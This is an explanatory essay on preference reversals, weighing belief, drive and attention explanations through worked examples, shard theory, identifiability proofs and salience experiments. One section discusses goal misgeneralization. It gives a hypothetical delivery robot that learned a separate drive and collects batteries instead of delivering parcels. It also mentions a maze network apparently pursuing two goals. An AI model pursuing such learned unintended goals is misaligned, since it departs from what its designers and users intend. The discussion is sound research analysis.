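# Context-triggered preference reversals as evidence of multiple internal drives

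## What a preference reversal is and the rival explanations of it

A preference reversal occurs when someone picks A over B in one context and B over A in another, although the options themselves are unchanged. Psychologists and economists have studied such reversals in people since the early 1970s, and similar questions now come up about trained AI systems. In both fields, researchers commonly infer what someone wants from what they choose. If the choices conflict, researchers can't make that inference and have to ask what differed inside the chooser.

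A diner orders fruit salad rather than chocolate cake from a menu on Monday. On Tuesday, in the same restaurant and at the same prices, the waiter brings round a trolley with both desserts, and the diner chooses the cake. Perhaps the diner has two competing dispositions, a wish to eat healthily and a liking for sweet things, and seeing the cake strengthened the liking for sweets. Or the diner may have learned from the trolley that the cake was fresh, which the menu didn't show. The diner's tastes and knowledge could also have stayed the same, with the sight of the cake drawing attention to how it would taste, so that the diner hardly thought about health.

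In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) ran two experiments on almost this choice. People chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while remembering a two- or seven-digit number. Those remembering seven digits were more likely to choose the cake. In the study's two-process model, the sight of food sets off a quick, automatic feeling, while thinking about the consequences takes mental effort, which the memory task uses up. *Notes on (Shiv and Fedorikhin 1999)*, a reader's summary, adds that the memory load mattered only when people had real food in front of them rather than photographs, a difference fairly close to that between the trolley and the menu.

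Even so, the result has more than one possible explanation. Two processes that favour opposite choices look like two competing dispositions. But remembering seven digits also leaves a person less attention for health, so someone with a single, fixed set of values would choose the same way. A change in beliefs is harder to support as an explanation, since memorising digits gives people no new information about the cake. Beliefs might still play a part, because the thoughts that the memory task crowds out are beliefs about how eating the cake will affect the person.

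### Options, contexts and three readings

A change in choice is a preference reversal only if the options stay the same. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, notes that some other economists preserve the assumption of stable preferences by creatively redefining what people choose between. For example, one could say that a cake in plain sight and a cake on paper are different goods, so the diner never reversed a preference. Any reversal can be explained away like this, so it is more useful to call two options the same when they deliver the same outcomes.

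Contexts can differ in wording or surroundings. A frame is one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes. For example, "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten dies" are two frames for the same operation. People tend to choose the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses. A cue is a feature of the situation, such as the trolley or a smell from the kitchen, that changes which option people choose without changing the outcomes.

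It can be hard to tell whether something is a cue. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) analysed 427 records of language models operating websites on a user's behalf. Discount banners and similar page features strongly influenced what these agents did, often overrode their deliberate reasoning and cut their exploration short. But a banner that announces a real price cut changes what the buyer pays, so a sensible shopper should respond to it. A discount banner counts as a cue only if the final price is the same with or without it.

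On the drive reading, the context changed which drive was active, or how strongly. A drive is a lasting disposition towards one kind of outcome. A context can activate it, and it can then guide many different actions. If the trolley activated a drive for sweet things, the diner should also be more willing to order a sweet wine or cross the street for a pastry. A habit of saying yes to waiters with trolleys would produce the cake order without making the diner more willing to do either of those things.

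Under the belief reading, the chooser's goal stays fixed, and the context changes what they believe about the options and their consequences. In Bernheim's example, Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. A red box holds apples and a yellow one holds pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas, so she picks yellow. If she looked inside the boxes again, she would pick red, even though her ranking of the fruits had not changed.

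On the attention reading the values are fixed too, and what the context shifts is attention among the attributes of the options, here taste and health. A simple formula puts the three readings side by side. Let the value of an option *x* be

$$V(x) = \sum_i a_i \, w_i \, b_i(x)$$

where *i* runs over the attributes, *b* is how much of each attribute the diner expects from the option, *w* is how much the diner cares about that attribute, and *a* is the attention it gets. Suppose the diner expects 7 units of taste and 2 of health from the cake, and 4 of taste and 7 of health from the salad, with every weight and every attention level at 1. The salad wins by 11 to 9. Any one of three changes turns the result round:

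| Context | What changes | Cake | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | nothing | 9 | 11 |
| Trolley, belief reading | expected taste of the cake rises from 7 to 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Trolley, drive reading | weight on taste doubles | 16 | 15 |
| Trolley, attention reading | attention to health halves | 8 | 7.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the difficulty they illustrate doesn't depend on them. Attention and weight multiply each other, so doubling the weight on taste and halving the attention to health give the same ratio between the two attributes, and so the same choice, whatever is on the trolley. Separating them requires changing something about the diner's situation as well as observing the choice. If the waiter mentions beforehand that the cake is fresh and the reversal disappears, that favours the belief explanation. If a note about calories on the trolley makes it disappear, attention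 looks more likely, unless the note told the diner something new.

### Reversals and random variation

People's choices also vary when the context stays the same. A diner who hardly cares might order salad on six evenings out of ten and cake on the other four, from the same menu, so a single switch is weak evidence of anything. In a systematic reversal, the chooser picks A more than half the time in one context and less than half the time in the other, over many choices and by a margin too large for chance. A cue that raises cake orders from 20 to 40 per cent has an effect but doesn't reverse the preference, because the diner still orders salad more often.

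The classic case comes from research that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic pioneered in 1971. They compared people's choices between two bets with the prices the same people put on each bet separately. The P bet offers a good chance of a modest sum, and the $ bet offers a small chance of a larger sum. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. Standard theory rules this out, since people should put a higher price on the bet they prefer. The reversal can also cost them money. Someone who values the $ bet at 6 dollars and the P bet at 5, but prefers the P bet in a straight choice, could buy the $ bet for 6, swap it for the P bet and sell that for 5. They would have lost a dollar and hold neither bet, and a trader could repeat the exchange with them.

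Careless errors might explain this pattern. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* sorts the answers into four groups. In two of them, people put the higher price on the bet they chose, and the other two are reversals. In a standard reversal, someone chooses the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet. A non-standard reversal is the opposite. If errors are equally common in choosing and in pricing, the two kinds of reversal should be equally frequent. For example, if 80 per cent of people truly prefer the P bet and each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, 9 per cent of cases will be standard reversals and 9 per cent non-standard.

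An imbalance between the two kinds of reversal usually suggests a systematic cause, but it isn't proof of one. Different error rates in the two tasks can also produce an imbalance. If pricing goes wrong three times in ten in the same example, and choice still goes wrong one time in ten, the figures become 23 and 11 per cent without any change in anyone's underlying preference. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* treated preference as partly random and still found a high degree of regularity within choices and within valuations. The two tasks seemed to evoke very different cognitive processes. Noise alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for these bets. This gives little support to the drive explanation in particular, because being asked for a price may just as well turn attention to the size of the prize.

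### What shard theory claims

The boldest version of the drive reading is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The theory starts from reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the post, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds. The reward makes the thoughts that preceded it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, more likely in similar situations. After enough such events, the person has a "friendship-shard", which pushes them to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

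A shard is a drive that past reinforcement built and that is activated by contexts like those in which the reinforcement happened. Pope and Turner use the word "drives" more narrowly, for a complicated set of motives written into the genes, and they deny that human values are anything of that kind. A shard is a drive in the broader sense because it produces a range of behaviors that serve one kind of outcome. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice and gradually learns to grab at the pouch, to move around in search of it, and to model where it might be.

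Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. The juice-shard bids for plans that the child believes will lead to juice, so its bids depend on the child's beliefs. If the child learns that the pouch is empty, the bids change while the shard stays the same, and an observer who sees only the behaviour could easily think the child's motives had changed.

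In this picture, different circumstances activate different computations, which can implement different values, so the same person may act inconsistently. From this, Pope and Turner conjecture that many well-known biases may be by-products of how reinforcement trains people and how their shards interact. In its less guarded summary, CHAI says the theory explains a range of human biases and quirks.

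The guarded version is the better one to keep in mind. In the online discussion, a reader asked for predictions that an experiment could falsify. The reply was that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, and that the theory as a whole is difficult to test because a person's present shards depend so sensitively on what happened to reinforce them in the past. This is a fair answer, but if an observer can suppose a suitable shard after every reversal, a reversal is only weak evidence of shards. Another commenter, broadly sympathetic, asked for a mathematical definition that would specify which neurons make up a shard and whether their number changes. A less friendly commenter thought most of the true claims were already familiar from work on predictive processing and on models of the mind as many agents.

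### The comparison with constructed preferences

Economists have their own account of context-dependent choice, called "constructed preference". One commenter put a passage from Bernheim's paper next to one from Pope and Turner, and suggested that shard theory might derive this account from first principles.

Bernheim distinguishes three ways to explain choices that look inconsistent. People may have true preferences that a faulty decision process distorts. They may have several sets of preferences that coexist or replace one another, which economists call "multiple selves". Or they may have no overall preference until they have to choose, which he thinks is more plausible. He imagines being worried about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at the same time. He has no total sensation of well-being then. If somebody asks how he is doing,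 he has to weigh these feelings on the spot, and the weights may depend on what the situation makes salient.

The reply to the commenter acknowledged that both views reject the idea of a hidden "true" utility function (a single scale that ranks all outcomes), avoid a separate explanation for each oddity, and give context a central role, through frames in Bernheim's view and through the situations that activate shards in shard theory. But Bernheim wants to judge people's welfare. He looks for contexts in which people correctly understand their options and draws what conclusions he can from their choices there. If somebody would accept anything from 3 to 5 dollars for an object, depending on the frame, he concludes only that it is worth between 3 and 5 dollars to them. Shard theory is instead meant to predict which circuits form in a brain, given its reward circuitry and initial wiring, and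 from that how the person will choose. The reply accepted the commenter's private suggestion that shard theory is a hypothesis about where context-sensitive preferences come from.

Calling preferences "constructed" settles little by itself, since Bernheim's shifting weights could reflect drives or attention. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, accept that people construct preferences but explain many apparent biases through beliefs. People in laboratory studies often face unfamiliar or fictitious options, so they infer the options' value from the context, and their preferences change with these reasonable inferences. Kanwal and Tran apply the idea of constructed preferences to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They object that most alignment approaches treat human preferences as fixed targets,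 and propose modeling them as states that change while people interact with AI.

### Why the answer matters for trained systems

Reinforcement also shapes many AI systems, so they might acquire several context-dependent drives, as Pope and Turner describe. The more common assumption is that a system has one goal. Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" when a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something its designers did not intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that they typically describe this as a mismatch between one learned utility function and the one people intended.

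Designers can build a system whose priorities shift. The agent in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) has an outer network that learns how much priority to give to achievement and how much to energy. It gave achievement full priority in 2,760 observed states, and in 2,576 of those (93.3 per cent) there was no battery left to collect. But an agent that valued both goals and never changed their priority would also turn to achievement once it knew the batteries were gone. The designers can tell the two kinds of agent apart because they can inspect the priorities directly, but someone who saw only the agent's movements could not. There is also a proof that, for choices in general, behaviour alone cannot determine the explanation.

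The two kinds of agent behave differently once the situation changes. Imagine a delivery robot that trained in a building where its charge was always low. One version has only a drive to deliver parcels, and picks up batteries because it needs them for that. Another has acquired separate drives to deliver parcels and to collect batteries. In the training building both stop for every battery they pass, so no test conducted there can tell them apart. If they are sent fully charged into a warehouse full of batteries, the first delivers its parcels, while the second may collect batteries instead. Accurate information about its charge and route would fix most of the first robot's mistakes, but the second could have all that information and still go after the batteries. Researchers have found a milder version of this problem in a maze-solving network that appears to pursue two goals.

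## What choices alone can and cannot reveal about beliefs and drives

Someone can choose either 5 dollars in cash or a ticket to a raffle for a box of chocolates that they would gladly pay 10 dollars for. They take the cash when they get this offer in an office, but take the ticket when they get it at the counter of the chocolate shop that runs the raffle. Either a model of changing beliefs or a model of changing drives can explain this reversal.

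In the belief model, the person's goal stays the same and only their estimate *p* of the chance of winning changes. The ticket is worth 10*p* to them, so they prefer it when *p* is above 0.5. They put *p* at 0.4 in the office, but in the shop they see a tall stack of prizes, conclude that many tickets win, and put *p* at 0.6.

In the drive model, the beliefs stay the same and two drives contribute to the value of each option. A drive for money gives the cash a value of 5 and the ticket a value of 4, because the person could resell the chocolates. A drive for sweet things gives the cash, which would buy a few sweets, a value of 2 and the ticket a value of 5. In the office the money drive has a weight of 0.8 and the sweet drive 0.2, and the smell of the shop swaps these weights.

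| Model | Place | Value of cash (A) | Value of ticket (B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Office | 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | A |
| Belief | Shop | 5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | B |
| Drive | Office | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 | A |
| Drive | Shop | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8 | B |

No amount of data on how strongly the person prefers each of these two options can tell the models apart, however precise it is, because nobody knows in advance what *p* is. In the office, the cash wins by 1 in the belief model but only by 0.2 in the drive model. But if *p* went from 0.48 to 0.72, the belief model would give the same margins as the drive model, 0.2 for the cash and then 2.2 for the ticket. In general, if the money drive has weight *w*, a believed probability of 0.8 − 0.4*w* gives the same margin in both models.

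### How many motives do the choices need?

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) study a more general version of this problem in *(A, f)*, where they describe each choice by the menu of options and a frame. Their frames include cues as well as wording. In one of their examples, a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue may affect which package people choose. They then consider an observer who knows that frames matter but doesn't know which frame was present. For each menu, this observer has only a list of the options that the person sometimes chose. Without further assumptions, any such list could have come from a frame-dependent chooser.

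Sometimes a change of motive does leave a trace in these lists. For example, a person might rank three holidays, then pick the best one on offer when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad mood. They would never pick the middle holiday from all three, but they would sometimes pick it over each of the others when offered just two. No single ranking explains this, because it would have to place one of the other holidays above the middle one, and the person would then always pick that holiday when offered just those two.

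Attention is harder to detect. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, the person considers only the few most noticeable options and picks their favorite. The observer can explain these choices with a single relation that puts one option above another when it is both more noticeable and better liked. But the relation would be the same if noticing and liking swapped roles. An observer who also knows how many options the person considered can tell the two apart, because choices made after considering one option reveal what the person notices first, and choices made after considering all of them reveal what the person likes.

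A researcher who suspects several drives also needs to know how many to assume. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for the smallest number of rankings needed to make every choice the best available option on at least one of them. They prove that with *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough. With ten options there are 1,023 possible menus, and nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from them. Adding rankings therefore weakens an explanation, because it can then fit more patterns. They also prove that when *N* is large, almost all patterns need the full *N* − 1.

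Even when a small number of rankings fits a person's choices, that doesn't prove the person has several drives. Suppose a customer picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings fit these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the customer may have a single goal, and may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook steak well.

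The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can also be far from the number of motives they have. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine may have one simple reason, perhaps that the cheapest is undrinkable, yet explaining their choices from a list of sixteen takes four rankings. There can also be fewer rankings than motives. Suppose a person goes by morality when the morally best option is decent enough, and otherwise by self-interest. They have two motives, but one ranking explains all their choices. It puts the decent options first, in order of morality, and then the rest, in order of self-interest. So consistent choices don't show that a person has only one drive.

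In the raffle example, both drives are active at once and the person adds up their values. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study models like this, where several selves' preferences combine into one decision, in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*. They find that such models typically yield no testable predictions unless the number of selves is limited, even if a researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine. To make shard theory testable, its supporters would therefore have to say beforehand how many shards there are, or which contexts activate them.

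### Why choices don't fix beliefs or goals

The belief model has a similar problem, because a change in what someone values can look like a change in what they believe. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man paralysed by a disease. His wife can buy insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent about whether to buy it. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she would enjoy money more if they could spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, the same indifference means she puts his chances at 75 per cent.

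In general, suppose a person gives state *s* of the world the probability $\mu(s)$, and $u_s$ measures how much they value each outcome in that state. An observer could replace $\mu$ with any other probabilities $\tilde\mu$, as long as neither set contains a zero, and adjust the values to compensate:

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s$$

Probability times value is then the same in every state, so the person would make exactly the same choices. In the raffle, someone could believe in both the office and the shop that the ticket has an even chance of winning. In the office, they would value everything at 0.8 times its normal worth if the ticket wins and 1.2 times if it loses. In the shop, the two multipliers would be swapped. The cash is then worth 5 in both places, while the ticket is worth 4 in the office and 6 in the shop, as in the belief model.

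This attitude to a raffle is unusual enough that a researcher could reasonably rule it out, but the wife's feelings about money are ordinary. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory infers beliefs from choices, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

So far, the person has always chosen the option with the highest value. Real people also make mistakes, which makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's biases. They prove that any reward function can fit any behavior, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Watching the agent in more situations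 doesn't necessarily solve this.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of a person's choices are absurd, so preferring simplicity isn't enough to find a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. The person in the raffle example might want nothing and act by rote. They might want only to take cash in offices and tickets in shops. Or they might want to avoid doing exactly that, and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they'll pay for wine. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent has the reverse goals and a planner that works against them.

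These arguments depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture. But the practical conclusion seems right. People judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior. An experimenter also needs assumptions, such as that people who know the odds will use them. With this assumption, the belief model and the drive model no longer fit the same data.

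### When the context is part of what people want

A choice can depend on context without a change of motive. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain choices by both the properties that motivate a person in a given context and a fixed ranking of bundles of such properties. Someone buying yoghurt, for example, may care whether it is low-fat but not whether its label has an odd number of letters. Dietrich and List distinguish two ways context can matter.

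Context-variance means that the context changes which properties motivate a person. For example, some situations make a shopper think about their diet and others don't. A property might start to matter because a drive became stronger or because the shopper noticed it, and context-variance covers both cases.

In context-relatedness, the person cares about the context itself or about how an option relates to it. A dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take a given slice when a larger one is on the plate, and leave it when there isn't one. The guest's values, which include politeness, are the same both times. A professor may vote for a university reform if the dean followed the proper procedure, and against it if not.

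In the raffle too, the person may take the ticket in the shop only because refusing it in front of the shopkeeper would be rude. If politeness counts as part of the outcome, the options differed between the two places, so there was no preference reversal in the strict sense. The experimenter can check this by letting the person choose in private.

Describing options by their properties also makes it possible to predict new choices. If the shopper wants low-fat food today, they will probably want low-fat cheese as well as low-fat yoghurt. A ranking of particular yoghurts gives no information about a yoghurt the shopper has never seen.

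### What a known goal makes it possible to recover

Behaviour reveals more when the researcher already knows the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study artificial agents that receive a goal as an instruction. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its situation and goal into an action. They prove that a researcher can work out how the environment behaves from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, without looking inside the agent.

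The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer. If it immediately goes to look for an engineer, a repair is probably less likely to succeed. By varying the two alternatives, the researcher can estimate the probability that each action leads to each result. If *P* is the true probability, $\hat P$ the estimate, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ its maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent, then

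$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the agent always does as well as a perfect one, goals of 51 steps give an estimate that is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.5), the same accuracy requires goals of 101 steps.

The proof requires a fully observable environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and be reasonably competent at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about these probabilities. The competence requirement may be looser in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from trained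 agents that failed completely at some goals.

They recover how the environment really works, which may differ from what the agent believes. To infer its beliefs, they have to assume that the agent has a model of the world and acts almost optimally according to that model. The method also requires knowing the agent's goal, and the belief and drive readings differ on what that goal is. If the person in the shop wanted only to maximise their winnings, taking the ticket would show that they believed *p* was above 0.5, but it wouldn't show this if the smell had made them want chocolate more.

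### Tests that separate the readings

An experimenter can't set a person's goal by instruction, but can change one part of the situation and see whether the reversal still occurs. The two raffle models lead to different predictions for several such changes. The comparison also includes the attention reading, in which the shop draws attention to taste.

| Test | Belief reading | Drive reading | Attention reading |
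|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same information in both places | Reversal disappears | Reversal remains | Reversal usually remains |
| Measure beliefs separately | Beliefs change with the place | Beliefs stay the same | Beliefs stay the same |
| Make chocolate unappealing, then vary the cash | Reversal can return | Reversal doesn't return | Reversal doesn't return |
| Offer a new way to get something sweet | No change | More people take it in the shop | More people take it in the shop |
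| Compare several cues for sweet things | Effects depend on what each cue tells people | Effects rise and fall together | Effects rise and fall together if the cues direct attention alike |

Suppose the experimenter shows the person, in both the office and the shop, that exactly four tickets in ten win. In the belief model the ticket is now worth 4 in both places, so the person always takes the cash. In the drive model the smell still changes the weights, but the reversal can disappear anyway. The cash was ahead by only 0.2 in the office, so if the news is better than the person expected and adds 0.3 to the ticket's value on each drive, they will take the ticket in both places. A safer test is to vary the cash and find the amount at which the person switches. If that amount is still higher in the shop, a difference in beliefs about the odds is an unlikely explanation, provided the person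 believed what they were told.

**Measuring beliefs separately.** The experimenter can ask people how likely they think they are to win, or pay them for accurate estimates. Payment brings back the problem of the wife and her insurance, but Tsakas proposes a way around it. Suppose her husband enters a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of getting the real drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he got, so her bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs. Suppose they imply a 60 per cent chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. These figures fit the known 50 per cent only if she gives him a 75 per cent chance of recovery overall, which implies a 60 per cent chance on the placebo. That 60 per cent is the chance of recovery she would have given him without the trial. The method fails if the drug has side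 effects that she cares about.

Even an accurate measurement of people's beliefs can mislead about what caused their choices. A person who suddenly craves chocolate may become more optimistic about winning it. They would then estimate higher odds and choose the ticket, although a drive started the process. Asking about the odds may also make people think about them for the first time.

Outcome devaluation means making a reward less wanted and then testing whether the action that earned it declines. Suppose the person eats enough chocolate beforehand that the prize's value to them falls from 10 to 8. In the belief model, the ticket is now worth 3.2 in the office and 4.8 in the shop, so the person chooses the cash in both places. In the drive model, they also choose the cash in both places if the chocolate completely satisfies the drive for sweet things, because only the money drive is left.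 The reversal disappears in both models, so this result doesn't distinguish them.

Lowering the cash distinguishes the two models. At 4 dollars the reversal returns in the belief model, because 4 lies between 3.2 and 4.8. In the drive model no amount of cash brings it back, because the money drive ranks the options the same way wherever the person is. This test works only if the meal removes the sweet drive entirely. If the meal only halves the values that the sweet drive gives to both options, the original reversal survives. And if people keep taking the ticket when they no longer want chocolate at all, the shop may be triggering a habit. Experiments on learned cues in animals and people were designed to detect such habits.

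**A new action.** Suppose the experimenter offers a bakery voucher or a bus ticket. The voucher is worth 1 to the money drive and 4 to the sweet drive, while the bus ticket is worth 3 and 2. With the office weights the bus ticket wins by 2.8 to 1.6, and with the shop weights the voucher wins by 3.4 to 2.2. A belief about the raffle doesn't affect this choice, but a broader belief might. If people in the shop come to believe that local baking is excellent, they will want the voucher more without any change of drive. The new option should therefore be something whose quality they already know well.

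If smells, photographs of cake and the sound of a whisk all activate one drive for sweet things, people who respond strongly to one of these cues should respond strongly to the others, but not necessarily to cues for company or safety. If the cues change beliefs instead, their effects should depend on the information each cue provides. But some people are more suggestible or answer more carelessly than others, and either difference would make unrelated effects correlate. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such shared patterns, can't by itself show whether the common cause is a drive.

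As with the diner's desserts, most of these tests don't separate drives from attention. The experimenter could ask people in both places to write down the price, the odds and the taste of each option before they choose. If the reversal then disappears, uneven attention probably caused it. But writing about the taste of chocolate might also activate the drive in people at the office. A better test needs a theory of what attracts attention, such as salience theory, in which contrast between the options determines which attributes stand out.

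## Attention and noise as explanations with a single value scale

In salience theory, people give extra weight to whatever stands out among their options. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) introduce the theory in *Salience and Consumer Choice* with the example of a shopper in a wine store choosing between a French syrah at 20 dollars and an Australian shiraz at 10. The shopper thinks the French wine is 50 percent better, but it costs twice as much, so they buy the Australian one. A few weeks later, they see the same wines at a restaurant, each marked up by 40 dollars, and order the French one. They value wine and money as they did before, but the price difference is striking in the store and hardly noticeable in the restaurant.

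Both wines cost more in the restaurant, so strictly speaking the options have changed. But the better bottle still costs 10 dollars more than the other, so the trade-off is the same.

### How salience theory works

Suppose the shopper values the French wine's quality at 30 dollars and the Australian wine's at 20, and will definitely buy one of the two. If they subtracted price from quality, the wines would tie in both places, at 10 dollars each in the store and −30 dollars each in the restaurant.

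In salience theory, the shopper first compares each attribute of a wine with the average level of that attribute among the options. If *a* is the wine's level and *ā* the average, one possible measure of salience is

$$\sigma(a, \bar a) = \frac{|a - \bar a|}{a + \bar a}$$

This function has the two properties the theory requires. Under "ordering", an attribute becomes more salient as it moves further from the average. Under "diminishing sensitivity", it becomes less salient when the same amount is added to both the attribute and the average, so a gap between 10 and 20 dollars is more noticeable than one between 50 and 60.

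The average price in the store is 15 dollars and the average quality is 25. For the French wine, price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14, and quality has 5/55, or 0.09, so price stands out. Price also stands out for the Australian wine, at 0.20 against 0.11 for quality. In the restaurant the average price is 55 dollars, and the salience of price falls to 0.04 for the French wine and 0.05 for the Australian. The salience of quality hasn't changed, so quality now stands out for both wines.

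The shopper then multiplies the salient attribute by 2/(1 + δ) and the other attribute by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. There is no distortion when δ is 1, and the shopper almost ignores the other attribute when δ is close to 0. If δ is 0.5, the multipliers are 4/3 and 2/3.

| Place | Salient attribute | French wine | Australian wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Price | 2/3 × 30 − 4/3 × 20 = −6.7 | 2/3 × 20 − 4/3 × 10 = 0 |
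| Restaurant | Quality | 4/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 60 = 0 | 4/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 50 = −6.7 |

The choice switches once the markup passes 10 dollars, because from then on the French wine offers more quality per dollar.

Adding a third bottle can reverse the shopper's choice between the original two. Suppose the store adds a wine that is exactly as good as the French one but costs 30 dollars. The average price rises to 20 dollars, which is what the French wine costs, so its quality now stands out instead of its price. The shopper now buys the French wine. The third bottle is a decoy, an option that hardly anyone would choose but that changes how people choose between the others. The theory predicts that overpriced decoys can win customers for the better product but not for the cheaper one. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of decoy experiments that found this asymmetry.

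Expectations also matter in the theory, because people compare prices with what they expected to pay as well as with the other prices on offer. Diners expect restaurant wine to be expensive, but if the store raised all its prices by 40 dollars overnight, the theory predicts that shoppers would notice the prices more and become more sensitive to them. So learning what a restaurant normally charges could change which wine someone orders, even if they learned nothing about the wines.

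### Focusing and relative thinking

In other attention theories, the weight people give an attribute depends on its range, the gap between its highest and lowest values among the options. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing model, people give more weight to attributes with a wider range. In the relative-thinking model of Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, they give less weight to those attributes, because any given difference looks smaller against a wider range.

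The two models can predict opposite reversals. For example, the earlier choice between two wines at store prices could also include one of two bad bottles. No one should choose either bad bottle, because at least one of the original wines is better and cheaper.

| Third bottle | Range of quality | Range of price | Choice under focusing | Choice under relative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 5, price 15 | 25 | 10 | French | Australian |
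| Quality 25, price 60 | 10 | 50 | Australian | French |

In salience theory, ordering resembles focusing and diminishing sensitivity resembles relative thinking. With the function and the δ used above, the theory makes the same predictions as focusing in both rows of this table. But the price range between the two wines is still 10 dollars after the restaurant's markup, so neither focusing nor relative thinking predicts the shopper's original reversal unless the shopper also compares the wines with buying nothing.

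Bordalo and colleagues object that the focusing model has trouble explaining an example from Savage. A car buyer will pay $17,500 for a car with a radio rather than $17,000 for one without, but wouldn't pay $500 for the radio separately. Diminishing sensitivity explains this, because $500 is hard to notice next to the price of a car.

Rival theories of attention weaken the attention explanation, because a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the reversal can find one that fits whichever way people switch. Shard theory has the same weakness. Researchers who use an attention theory therefore have to specify beforehand what will stand out.

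### Experiments on salience

Salience theory does say this, and experimenters have mostly tested it on gambles. Here people compare what two bets pay in each possible event, and the events with the largest contrasts get extra weight. If event *s* has probability $p_s$ and is the $k_s$-th most salient, its weight is

$$\pi_s = \frac{p_s\,\delta^{k_s}}{\sum_j p_j\,\delta^{k_j}}$$

Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2025) report a favourable result in *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices Under Risk*. They changed the numbers that participants saw without changing the amounts they could end up with. In one version, described in their 2021 manuscript, participants had 160 Danish kroner and could bet up to 100 of them. Each krone they bet returned 1.1 kroner with a 60 per cent chance and 0.1 otherwise, and each of the 100 they did not bet returned 0.4. In another version, they had 110 kroner, and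 all three returns were 0.5 higher. In both versions, someone who bet *y* kroner ended up with 100 + 0.7*y* or 100 − 0.3*y*.

But the ratios between the returns differ. In the first version, the safe return is four times the bad one, while the good return is only 2.75 times the safe one, so the bad outcome stands out. In the second, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.8, so the good outcome stands out. Salience theory therefore predicts larger bets in the second version. Participants bet an average of 77 kroner in the first version and 18 per cent more in the second.

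This result is good evidence for diminishing sensitivity. Many rival theories, including focusing, predict no difference because the final outcomes are identical. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that people tend to take more risks with money they have just been given, which would have the opposite effect on the bets. One version of prospect theory, in which people judge the investment separately from their total wealth, could explain the result, but only with parameter values far from those in earlier studies.

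Salience theory does worse when the test concerns how two bets are linked. For example, a risky bet might pay 125 with a 33 per cent chance, and a safer one 120 with a 34 per cent chance. A single spin of a wheel can settle both bets, so that if one wins, the other usually does too, or their results can be independent.

| Draws | Chance | Risky bet pays | Safer bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 33% | 125 | 120 |
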